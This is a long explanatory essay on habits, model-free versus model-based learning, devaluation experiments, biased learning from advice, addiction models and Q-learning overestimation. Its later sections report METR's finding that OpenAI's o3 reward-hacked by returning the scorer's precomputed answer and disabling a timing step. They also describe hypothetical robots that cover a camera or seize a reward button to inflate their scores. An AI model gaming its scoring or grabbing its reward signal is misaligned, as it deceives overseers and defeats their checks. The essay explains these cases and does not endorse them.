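A stored value can be right when an agent learns it and become wrong later, as the commuter's value for the bridge did when the bridge closed. It can also become wrong if the agent stops wanting the reward, even when nothing in the world changes. Unlike a superstition, a habit based on such a value was justified when the agent learned it.

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test for habits that persist when goals change. They make a reward worthless and check whether the action that earned it stops. These habits have been much harder to produce in people than in rats.

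### Spoiling a rat's food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the first food by making them ill after they ate it. A control group got an aversion to the second food instead. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got any food for it, those with an aversion to the first food pressed less than the control group.

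Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike one of the foods, so neither general sickness nor fear of the box can explain the difference. The rats must have known which of the two foods the lever produced.

The argument depends on leaving out the food in the last stage. Suppose pressing has a stored value of 10 in both groups and the learning rate is 0.2. The rats became ill after eating, not after pressing, so illness leaves the lever's value at 10. If the lever still delivered food, and the spoiled food was worth −5, one press would lower the value to 7 and a second to 4.6. A model-free rat would soon press less, just as a planner would. When the lever delivers nothing, every press earns 0, and the value falls from 10 to 8 to 6.4 in both groups. A model-free learner should therefore show no difference between the groups. To press less from the start, a rat has to combine two facts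 it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) gives response rates for a similar experiment. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Straight after the session, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. Another eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. During the session, the two groups had performed the second action 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. The next day, with no sugar water available, both groups averaged fewer than 3.5 actions a minute. The rats injected immediately performed the second action much less often than the others, but performed the first action just as often.

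Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that a rat may have to taste the food again after the illness to learn that it now dislikes it. In their second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again cut back on the first action. The researchers think the second action, being close to the food, responds to a more direct process that doesn't require tasting the food again. If they are right, a planning rat can correctly predict that the chain of actions leads to sugar and still work for it, because its model contains an old estimate of how good sugar is. Outdated values can therefore mislead a planner too, if nothing has prompted it to revise them.

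### How training removes the effect

Making rats dislike a food, which is called devaluation, doesn't always reduce how much they press a lever for it. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes a 1980 experiment in which Adams found that rats kept pressing after devaluation. Adams suspected that they had trained for too long, and in 1982 he published a series of experiments that varied the training. The table is based on Nelson's account. The numbers of presses are approximate where the lever delivered food only once every nine or ten presses.

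| Presses | Rewards earned | Other conditions | Did the aversion reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Every press rewarded | Yes |
| 500 | 500 | Every press rewarded | No |
| 500 | 100 | Training packed into 2 days | Yes |
| 500 | 100 | Training spread over 10 days | No |
| 550 | 100 | No extra food | Yes |
| 4,550 | 500 | No extra food | No |
| 550 | 100 | Hundreds of free pellets as well | No |

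The top two rows show the effect of overtraining. After 100 rewards, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less than rats without one, but after 500 rewards they pressed just as much. When Adams let the lever deliver food again, the overtrained rats with an aversion also cut back. They had disliked the food all along but hadn't acted on this until pressing brought the food back. *Stimulus control of habits* reported the same contrast in 2023. Its rats ignored the aversion when tested without food but clearly responded to it when tested with food.

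The other rows show that a habit depends on more than how often the rat has pressed. The same 500 presses and 100 rewards produced a habit when Adams spread them over ten days but not when he packed them into two. Free pellets, delivered while the lever was out of reach, also helped to produce a habit. These pellets could not have raised the value of pressing under the commuter's rule, and they added no practice. But the rats that received them had also spent more days in the box, so spacing may explain part of the effect.

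Whether rats ignore devaluation also depends on how the lever delivers food. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, a press delivers food only once some time has passed since the last reward. If that time averages a minute, a rat pressing ten times a minute earns about 0.91 rewards a minute, and one pressing twenty times earns about 0.95, only 5 per cent more. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats trained on interval schedules ignored devaluation while rats trained on ratio schedules did not, even when the experimenters matched the probability that a press was rewarded or the time between rewards. One explanation is that the interval rats no longer experienced much connection between how fast they pressed and how much food they got.

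Overtraining also produces habits less reliably than the 1982 result suggests. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on two actions for the same reward, one moderately and the other extensively, and the rats cut back on both equally after devaluation. The rats had also learned a third action for a different reward, and having several actions and rewards may have kept them aware of what each action earned. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions but responded to it after 16, the opposite of the usual pattern. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) found in its first experiment that rats trained on two levers ignored devaluation when food became available every 15 seconds on average, but not when the average was 90 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule had also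 received more food, which fits the effect of Adams's free pellets.

Even a habitual rat seems to keep its knowledge of what the lever produces. Nelson reviews experiments in which switching off the infralimbic cortex, a small part of the frontal cortex, made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. In Nelson's own experiments, changing the size or schedule of the reward after long training had a similar effect. Habits formed as responding became stable, and disrupting a well-established routine was enough to weaken them. Training therefore seems to change which knowledge controls the rat's behaviour, without erasing the rest.

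### What rats learn without reward

In devaluation, a rat has to use what it knows about a reward that has lost its value. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested the opposite case in 1930 by introducing a reward after the rats had had time to learn. One group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. Each rat made one run a day, and the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. A teaching exercise published by UCF reports that the third group's wrong turns fell from roughly 16 to 5.

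A simple model-free learner could not do this. For the first ten days, the reward and every stored value are zero, so there is no prediction error to learn from. On day 11, the food raises the value of the last turn only, and value then moves back one turn per daily run, as it did at the commuter's junction. The maze had 14 choice points, so the first turn would gain no value until day 24.

Some model-free learners are faster because they share the credit for a reward among all recent actions, but even these would start learning the route on day 11 as if they had never seen the maze. The rats matched others that had already had 11 rewarded runs, so they must have learned something from their earlier wandering. Tolman called this latent learning, which Ormrod (2008) defines as learning that does not show in behaviour.

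Tolman concluded that the rats had a map, but the experiment does not show that they searched it step by step. In 1993 Peter Dayan described a method now called the successor representation, in which a learner stores how often each situation leads to each later one. When food appears somewhere, the learner multiplies these stored predictions by the new reward to get new values at once. Such a learner could pass Tolman's test without planning, but it would do worse if someone moved the walls, because its stored predictions depend on the old routes through the maze.

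### Can practice create habits in people?

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect of overtraining in humans. People pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. After one day of training, people pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. After three days of training, they kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect five times. In two experiments, people pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise, and the experimenters then disconnected the source on one side. In another, people earned coins and then learned that some of the coins had become worthless. The last two repeated the snack experiment in New York and Amsterdam. The table shows how much practice each group had, counted as trials with each signal in the first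 three experiments and as average presses in the other two.

| Task | People | Less practice | More practice | Evidence against a practice effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shock | 74 | 2 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4 | 48 or 96 | 0.7 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 | 160 | 4.0 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 | 8,642 | 4.0 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 | 11,407 | 3.7 |

The last column gives Bayes factors. A value of 4 means the results were four times as probable if practice did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did, and a value of 1 favours neither possibility. The noise experiment gave slight evidence of a practice effect, but not in the expected pattern, since people with the most practice responded to devaluation about as well as people with the least.

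The snack experiments most directly show the failure to create habits through extra practice. In New York, after one day of practice, people sped up by 0.42 presses a second for the snack they still wanted and slowed down by 0.24 for the one they no longer wanted, a gap of 0.66. If practice had created a habit, the gap should have been smaller in the group that practised for three days, but it was 0.84. In Amsterdam, the gap was 1.41 after one day and 1.39 after three.

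People in these experiments still pressed to some extent for things they no longer wanted, but more practice did not make them do it more. In Amsterdam, people with more practice were more likely to report that they pressed without having to remember to. De Wit and colleagues consider several reasons why their behaviour did not show the same difference. People heard every day that they needn't press for a snack they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's participants had heard the instructions only on the first day. Her participants also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to keep their goals in mind. The training may also have been too short. One diary study found that a new everyday habit took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254.

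Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this last explanation. De Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. This is what should happen if the surroundings trigger the action.

Later experimenters had more success. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key to press for each symbol, then changed some of the keys. People who had practised for days pressed the old keys when they had to answer within a fraction of a second, but not when they had time to prepare. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people played a phone game in daily life, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay sensitive, even though they had practised more and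 earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a method that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. Its first experiment had to exclude about half the participants and the next about 30 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that the responses resemble people's real habits.

These successes suggest that people do form habits but can usually override them when they have time and a reason to. If so, a devaluation test mostly measures how well people pursue their current goals rather than how strong their habits are.

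### The two-step task

Because habits were hard to train, many researchers turned to the two-step task, which compares the two kinds of learning in a single session. Nathaniel Daw and four colleagues introduced it in 2011. In the version with spaceships, ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the blue planet, each 70 per cent of the time. The chance of finding treasure on each planet drifts slowly, so players have to keep learning.

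Suppose a player values both ships and both planets at 0.5, and treasure counts as 1. The player picks ship A, which makes an unusual flight to the blue planet, and finds treasure there. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free player raises the value of ship A to 0.6. A planner raises the value of the blue planet to 0.6 and then works out the value of each ship:

ship A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

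ship B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to ship B. The table shows what each player would do after all four possible results.

| Flight | Result | Model-free player, A and B | Planner, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Treasure | 0.60 and 0.50: repeats A | 0.57 and 0.53: repeats A |
| Unusual | Treasure | 0.60 and 0.50: repeats A | 0.53 and 0.57: switches |
| Usual | Nothing | 0.40 and 0.50: switches | 0.43 and 0.47: switches |
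| Unusual | Nothing | 0.40 and 0.50: switches | 0.47 and 0.43: repeats A |

Both players respond the same way after a usual flight, so all the evidence for telling them apart comes from unusual flights. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people, using abstract symbols instead of spaceships. On average, treasure made people more likely to repeat their choice, as it would for a model-free player, but this effect was smaller after an unusual flight, as it would be for a planner. They concluded that people use both methods. They also found signs of both in the activity of the striatum, a part of the brain that responds to reward prediction errors.

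In 2016, Claire Gillan and colleagues used the task to study mental health in more than a thousand people online. They grouped answers to several questionnaires into broader sets of symptoms. People who reported more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts planned less in the task, and these symptoms predicted weak planning better than those related to anxiety and depression did. The effect was small, and the study could not show whether weak planning causes compulsions or the reverse.

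This finding could mean that compulsive people have strong habits, or that their planning is too weak to override their habits. De Wit and colleagues favour the second explanation. In an earlier study, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who did badly in a devaluation task also knew less about which response earned which outcome, but their errors were unrelated to how well they knew which response went with which signal.

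If the model-free score in the two-step task measured habit, people with high scores should also adjust poorly when a reward loses its value (devaluation). De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, but model-free scores were unrelated to how well they adjusted. Even more unexpectedly, an exploratory analysis in the phone-game experiment found that model-free learning was associated with greater sensitivity to devaluation, while planning was unrelated to it. These results give some support for using the planning score to measure goal-directed behaviour, but little for using the model-free score to measure habit.

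### When a planner looks model-free

The model-free score may not measure model-free learning. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to suspect this while using a two-step task to study habits. They found that reward sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects. They expected this to reduce confusion, but were surprised that all evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

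In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) concluded from new experiments, simulations and older data that people mostly plan in this task. However, they often plan with a wrong model, which makes them look partly model-free.

Suppose a player always plans, using knowledge of where the ships usually go, but treats unusual flights as flukes and learns less from them, with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.4. If the player takes ship A and finds treasure, A ends up 0.08 ahead of ship B after a usual flight, but only 0.02 behind after an unusual one. On average, treasure therefore shifts the player's preference by 0.03 towards the ship just chosen, and finding nothing has the opposite effect. Under the standard analysis, this average effect of reward would count as model-free learning, although the player never stored a value for a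 ship.

Small changes to the task can cause similar problems. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) examines how such changes alter the way model-based and model-free learners should behave. An analysis that distinguishes the two kinds of learner in the original task may not do so in a modified one.

The claim that people hardly ever learn in a model-free way is still in dispute. When other researchers repeated the central experiment with 59 people and detailed instructions, the choices did not look purely model-based. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) instead gave people a simpler version of the task without first explaining how it worked. At first, people mostly repeated whatever had just earned a reward. With experience, a minority began to plan, and planning increased sharply after the experimenters explained the task's structure. Good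 instructions may therefore both remove a misunderstanding and supply a model that many people would not have built for themselves, and most situations outside the laboratory come without instructions.

### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig question whether habits have anything to do with stored values. In their theory, an action becomes a habit because the agent repeats it. Each time the agent acts, the habit strength H of that action rises and the strength of every alternative falls:

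chosen action: H ← H + α(1 − H)

other actions: H ← H − αH

Neither line includes reward. Reward matters only at the start, when it gives the agent a reason to repeat the action. With α at 0.005, strength reaches 39 per cent of its maximum after 100 repetitions and 92 per cent after 500, so the rule can explain why Adams's rats became habitual between 100 and 500 rewarded presses. A stored value with the same learning rate would rise towards its final level at the same speed, so both theories fit that result.

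The two rules differ when an action stops working. Suppose someone flicks a light switch on entering a room, but the bulb has failed. Under the commuter's rule, with a learning rate of 0.2, ten failures would reduce the value of flicking the switch to 11 per cent of what it was. Under the repetition rule, every useless flick strengthens the habit. The habit ends only when something else, such as a deliberate decision, makes the person act differently often enough.

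Adams's results do not fit the simplest version of this theory, because the rats that pressed 500 times in two days hadn't formed a habit and free pellets helped create one without any pressing. Miller and colleagues add a component that sets how much control habit has, based partly on how closely actions and results are connected. This helps explain why interval schedules produce habits so easily. Whether it also explains the effect of spreading the same training over more days is less clear.

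If the theory is right, human habits are "model-free" only in the sense that they contain no model. They would not come from model-free learning, which uses rewards to learn values or a policy. The commuter's stored values would belong with goal-directed behaviour, because they estimate how good an action is.

Some habits may also consist of whole sequences of actions. Nelson quotes a man who set out to fetch his car but, passing through the porch, put on his boots and gardening jacket as if to work in the garden. According to a note on the research blog idiolect, a model-free learner evaluates every action separately, while an agent that has joined several actions into a sequence evaluates them only when the sequence ends. Such an agent may plan which sequence to start and then complete it without considering each step. On this account, the man's choices in the porch would look habitual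 even if a plan had started the sequence.

### Learning without reward prediction errors

In 2025 the psychologist Anne Collins published an analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that applies the same idea to a task in which people clearly do learn from reward. People see a series of pictures and learn by trial and error which of three keys is correct for each one. They learn quickly with two or three pictures and more slowly with six. Researchers had usually explained this with two processes: working memory, which holds a few recent results, and a slower model-free process that gradually learns the value of each key.

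Collins found that a different slow process fitted the data better. It strengthens the tendency to press whichever key the person has just pressed, whether or not that key was correct. This process can still help people to choose correctly, because working memory influences which keys they press. Suppose working memory leads someone to press the correct key for a picture 60 per cent of the time and each of the two wrong keys 20 per cent of the time. A process that only counts presses will favour the correct key by three to one over each wrong key, and can keep doing so after working memory no longer holds the answer for that picture.

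The main evidence comes from people's mistakes. If people learn values, pressing a wrong key for a picture should make them less likely to press it for that picture again, whereas a repetition process would make them more likely to. When people had many pictures to learn, they did not avoid their earlier mistakes as a value learner would. So gradual improvement through reward, long taken as the mark of model-free learning, does not by itself show that a person has learned values.

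In Collins's account, working memory records which keys were correct, so reward still determines what people do first and, through that, what they come to repeat. The task also gives reliable feedback on a small number of pictures. People may learn differently when rewards depend on chance and a single result is weak evidence of which choice is better. Averaging over many results would then help more, and remembering the latest few would help less.

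Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn had already warned in 2020, in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, against sorting all behaviour into model-based and model-free. Both kinds of learning rely on other processes, such as attention, memory and a way of deciding what counts as the same situation. A forgetful planner and a value learner who mixes up two situations may make the same choices. An analysis that allows only two explanations will attribute the effects of working memory, repetition and misunderstanding to one or the other. If someone is scored as 40 per cent model-free, the figure may measure how far that person departs from one particular ideal planner, and the departure could have any of these causes.

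## Is reward-driven learning really hard to deceive?

The argument that model-free learning is hard to deceive depends on what goes into a stored value. Under the commuter's rule, an action's value is a weighted sum of the rewards that followed it, plus whatever remains of the starting value. A false story is not a reward, so it never enters the sum. Even if a story could raise the starting value, experience would shrink the error. With a learning rate of 0.2, an action that starts 10 points too high is 1.1 points too high after ten tries and 0.1 after twenty. An agent that keeps choosing a bad option therefore learns that it is bad, whatever it has been told.

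A reward-driven learning algorithm is hard to deceive with a false story, but a person learning from rewards may not be, because the same brain processes both the story and the rewards. Psychologists have tested this by giving people false advice about which option gives the most reward and then letting them learn from results.

### False advice against experience

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose between options that paid off with different probabilities, after falsely telling each person that one option was the best or the worst. People followed the advice even though their own results contradicted it.

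In *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood*, Decker, Lourenco and colleagues (2015) turned the task into a game about a hungry mouse. Players chose between two mouseholes, then saw a happy mouse with cheese if they had chosen correctly or a sad mouse if they had not. In one pair, the better hole held cheese 70 per cent of the time and the worse one 30 per cent, but an on-screen hint recommended the worse hole. Another pair had the same odds but no hint. Each pair appeared 60 times.

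Players of all ages followed the hint at first, then gradually moved towards the better hole. In a final test without feedback, they chose between the recommended hole and the equally bad hole from the other pair. Someone who had learned only from results should have picked each about half the time.

| Age group | People | Chose the recommended hole |
|---|---|---|
| Children (6–12) | 30 | 61% |
| Adolescents (13–17) | 31 | 54% |
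| Adults (18–34) | 26 | 81% |

Adults learned better than the other groups when there was no hint, so poor learning can't explain their bias. Decker and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex, which handles rules and instructions, has weaker connections to the brain's reward-learning areas before adulthood, but they did not measure brain activity. The hint came from a screen, and advice from a friend or parent might affect teenagers differently.

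Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, gave adults 80 trials with the falsely advised pair. The 103 people in the analysis chose the better symbol less than half the time overall, although they kept improving to the end. In the final test, the odds of their picking the recommended symbol over an equally poor one were almost five to one. Seven people with a particular combination of two dopamine-related genes showed no sign of moving away from the advice, and all of them picked the recommended symbol every time in the final test. Seven people are too few to conclude much about the genes.

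Experience did correct people in these studies, but slowly. If the advice had only raised a starting value, its effect should have mostly disappeared after 60 or 80 trials.

### Does advice change learning or only choice?

Doll and colleagues proposed two ways the effect of advice could last. The advice might distort learning, so that successes with the recommended option count for more and failures count for less. Or the brain's reward system might learn the true values, but the advice overrides them when the person chooses. In the second case, the advice does not deceive the reward-driven system.

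Their own data supported distorted learning, as did a follow-up, *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias* (2011). *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* interprets the earlier evidence the same way. Decker and colleagues also found that a model with distorted learning described their adults better than one without. At the recommended hole, the typical adult multiplied the effect of each success by 3.3 and divided the effect of each failure by 3.3, so the learning rate for successes was about 11 times the rate for failures. In the long run, this would give a hole with a true 30 per cent chance of success a stored value of 82 per cent.

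That is higher than the 70 per cent for the better hole, so a player with these settings should end up preferring the recommended one. In the experiment, adults moved away from it during training. Decker and colleagues compared this model only with one that had no bias, so they could not say whether a model with a bias in choice would have done better.

Tardiff and colleagues made that comparison. In the model that fitted best, people learn the true values but add a fixed bonus to the recommended option whenever they choose. Suppose all values start at 0.5 and the bonus is 0.3. The table shows how the recommended hole would compare with its alternatives under Decker's odds.

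| Stage | Recommended hole, with bonus | Rival hole | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 | Recommended |
| End of training | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.7 | Rival |
| Final test | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 | Recommended |

A fixed bonus for the recommended option can therefore explain why people abandon bad advice during training and still favour that option afterwards. In Tardiff's data, this model beat the distorted-learning model in both the training and test phases. The training data did not clearly distinguish it from a model in which advice also acts on choice, but less so as the person becomes more certain.

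Brain scans, however, suggest that advice affects learning itself. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) studied 21 people who chose among four decks of cards after reading advice from someone who had already played. The participants took 41.5 per cent of their cards from the recommended deck and 21.5 per cent from another deck with identical payoffs, and the gap lasted throughout the experiment. The model that best explained this adds a bonus to every result from the recommended deck. If the bonus is 2 points, a loss of 1 point counts as a gain of 1. Two connected areas deep in the brain, which responded more to gains than to losses, also responded more strongly to results after people had followed the advice.

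If Biele and colleagues are right, advice can alter a stored value by changing how rewarding the results are. This bias can still be useful. In their simulations, learners with the bonus usually earned more than learners whose starting expectations were raised by the advice, even when the advice was right only half the time. They stayed on a good option for longer when the advice was good, and bad advice did little harm unless the task was hard and the bonus large. Of the 21 people studied, 16 had received good advice.

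Instructions may not affect learning in some parts of the brain. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* studied how people learn which cues warn of a shock. When the experimenters announced that the cues had changed, people's skin responses switched almost completely. Learning signals in the striatum also changed with the instructions, but those in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, did not. The old argument may therefore hold for some learning systems in the brain but not others.

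### When the reward is a report

In the mousehole game, the reward was a picture indicating that the player had chosen correctly. People outside the laboratory also learn from reported results, such as bank statements or teachers' marks, which someone can falsify.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, had 204 people choose between pairs of slot machines. One machine in each pair paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The players never saw the true results, but one of three computer characters told them whether they had won. They knew that one character always told the truth, one did so 75 per cent of the time and one did so half the time. Their bonus depended on the true results.

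A character that lies half the time is no more informative than a coin toss, yet players were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after this character reported a win than after it reported a loss. They learned much more from the character that never lied, so they did discount unreliable reports, though not enough. Players learned from the random reports in only one of the two experiments. They knew how often the character lied, but nobody had told them that this made its reports random.

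A simple model-free learner doesn't discount at all, because it treats every reported win as a reward. If a machine truly pays with probability p and the reports are true with probability c, the learner will see wins at this rate:

reported wins = cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

| Reports that are true | Better machine appears to pay | Worse machine appears to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
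| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Occasional false reports slow this learner down without reversing its preference. Once more than half the reports are false, it comes to prefer the worse machine, and further practice makes it choose that machine more consistently. A planner that knew how often the reports were false could avoid this error by treating each report as evidence for the opposite result.

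### A drug that learning can't discount

Addictive drugs may deceive a learner more directly, by acting on the signal it learns from. The activity of dopamine neurons is much like a reward prediction error. The neurons respond to an unexpected reward but stop responding to it once the animal has learned to expect it. Cocaine and similar drugs raise dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expected.

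The neuroscientist David Redish turned this into a theory in *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004). He added to the prediction error a drug effect, D, that no expectation can cancel:

error = whichever is larger: (r + V − Q + D) or D

Suppose a drug gives a real reward of 2 points and nothing afterwards, D is 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. If D simply increased the reward, the drug's value would settle at 3. Under Redish's rule the error never falls below 1, so each use raises the value by at least 0.2. The drug overtakes an alternative worth 10 points on the 45th use, and after 100 uses its value is 21. If the drug then becomes harmful and its real reward drops to −5, its value still rises by 0.2 with each use, so the repeated losses that are supposed to protect a model-free learner have no effect.

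Some dopamine recordings fit the theory. According to the review *Disordered gambling*, animals that gave themselves cocaine showed dopamine responses both to the cue that predicted the drug and to the drug itself. With a natural reward, the response shifts from the reward to the cue. The review describes the results of tests in people as less clear.

A stricter test uses an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food perfectly, an animal learns little about a light later added to it, because no prediction error is left to learn from. Under Redish's theory, a drug always produces a prediction error, so the light should gain value anyway. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and two colleagues tested this with rats that gave themselves cocaine. Contrary to the prediction, the tone did block learning about the light. The strongest version of the theory therefore seems to be wrong about cocaine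 in rats, although the result doesn't rule out the weaker idea that drugs exaggerate prediction errors. A more recent study, *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, still calls persistent drug-induced errors a leading hypothesis.

People with addictions often know that the drug is bad for them. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) models decisions as having several levels, from abstract thought down to habit. The drug gradually inflates its own value at the habitual levels, while its value at the abstract level stays low. If this is right, addiction contradicts the common claim that reward-driven learning is harder to deceive than reasoning, because the person's reasoning is accurate and the values learned from reward are wrong.

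### Why gamblers keep playing

*Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's theory treats drugs as uniquely able to cause addiction. But people also become addicted to gambling, which involves no drug. The usual explanation is that irregular rewards are especially compelling.

The commuter's rule doesn't predict this. Suppose a slot machine costs 1 point to play and has an 8 per cent chance of paying 10, so the player loses 0.2 points a game on average. With a learning rate of 0.2, one win raises the machine's value from 0 to 1.8, and five losses in a row push it below zero, at which point a player who follows the rule walks away. The chance that the five games straight after the win are all losses is 66 per cent. The review *Nonhuman gamblers* calls such learning models "normative" because they prescribe how an agent should act to earn the most reward. A theory has to add something to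 these models to explain why people go on playing at a loss.

The player could also learn more from wins than from losses. If learning from wins is three times as fast, the estimated chance of winning averages about 21 per cent instead of 8, and playing then seems to earn about 1 point a game.

Another possible addition is uncertainty about whether anything has changed. Animals that have received food irregularly usually keep responding for longer after the food stops than animals that received it every time. The commuter's rule predicts the opposite. The value of an action that always earned 1 point falls below 0.05 after 14 failures, while the value of one that earned a point a tenth of the time does so after four. But an agent trying to work out how the machine behaves has good reason to persist after irregular rewards. If the machine used to give a point every time, a single failure shows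 that it has changed. If it gave a point a tenth of the time, it has to fail 29 times in a row before the chance of such a run without any change drops below 5 per cent. Irregular rewards may therefore be more confusing for an agent with a model of the machine than for one that only averages results.

### High scores without the work

Programmers who train an agent by reward have to choose something to measure, and that measure may not match what they want. In reward hacking, the agent scores well on the measure without doing what the programmers intended.

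METR, which tests advanced AI models, described several cases of cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster version of a piece of code. Instead, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. It also disabled a step the program needed to time the code properly. METR found cheating in about 30 per cent of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks and in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts at a broader set. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference. When METR asked o3 whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

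This case isn't purely model-free. OpenAI had trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning, but o3 was not learning during METR's tests, and it found these tricks by reasoning about the scoring program. The tests do not show which part of the training led it to use them.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points whenever its camera sees no dirt, and it learns to cover the camera. Its stored value for covering the camera is 10, and it receives 10 points each time, so its prediction is correct. The owner, who looks at the score and concludes that the floor is clean, is deceived. In Redish's theory of addiction, by contrast, the learner is wrong, because it stores a value of 21 for something that gives it 2.

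Learning from results does not protect against reward hacking, because the agent has learned to produce exactly those results. More training will make the robot better at covering the camera, and only the owner can discover the problem, by checking the floor.

### Values that inflate by themselves

A model-free learner can also overestimate its rewards when they are honest and nobody has tampered with anything. The best-known example comes from Q-learning, a standard model-free method. After each action, Q-learning uses the highest stored value in the new situation as its estimate of future reward:

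Q ← Q + α(r + highest next Q − Q)

The highest of several noisy value estimates is usually too high, which is the optimizer's curse again. But here the learner also carries the error into its value estimates for earlier actions, as if it were real expected reward.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* with two situations, A and B. The agent starts in A. If it goes right, the episode ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it gets 0 and arrives in B, where it has many actions available. Each ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Going left is a mistake because it loses 0.1 points on average.

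Suppose B has ten actions and the agent stores the plain average of each action's results. The table shows how good B appears, on average, if the agent has tried every action equally often.

| Tries of each action | Apparent value of B | True value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0.39 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

Going left to B looks better than going right until the agent has tried each action at B about 240 times. In Sutton and Barto's simulation, the agent made a random move 10 per cent of the time, so even an agent that knew going right was better would have gone left in 5 per cent of episodes. The Q-learning agent at first went left far more often than right, and it stayed above 5 per cent throughout. Its mistake fades because each trip to B tests the action that looks best and usually lowers its estimated value. The argument about repeated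 losses therefore holds in this case, but the correction can take hundreds of episodes.

Hado van Hasselt published a remedy called double Q-learning in 2010. The agent keeps two separate sets of values, Q₁ and Q₂, and tosses a coin after each action to decide which set to update. When it updates Q₁, it uses Q₁ to pick the action that looks best in the new situation, but takes that action's value from Q₂:

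Q₁ ← Q₁ + α(r + Q₂ of the action that Q₁ ranks highest − Q₁)

When it updates Q₂, the two sets swap roles. An action may rank highest in Q₁ because of lucky rewards, but Q₂ did not learn from the experiences that produced them. In Sutton and Barto's example, the value taken from Q₂ therefore averages about −0.1 once Q₂ has had enough updates, and the agent soon learns to go right.

Double Q-learning can underestimate values instead. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and Q₁ ranks the wrong one higher 20 per cent of the time. The value taken from Q₂ will then average 0.8 instead of 1. In 2016 van Hasselt and two colleagues showed that overestimation also matters in large programs. A well-known Q-learning program that played Atari video games greatly overestimated its future scores in some of them. A double version reduced the overestimates and played several games much better.

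### Would a planner seize the reward signal?

A model-free robot will learn to cover its camera only if it happens to cover it and gets rewarded, but a planner can come up with the idea without trying it. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for cleaning a room, and its owner can also give it 100 points by pressing a button on a remote control. If the robot scores every plan by its predicted reward, and its model correctly predicts what the button does, then its best plan is to steal the remote, even if it has never touched one. This can happen without anyone deceiving the robot. Researchers call this wireheading, which means seeking the reward signal itself instead of the things that normally produce it.

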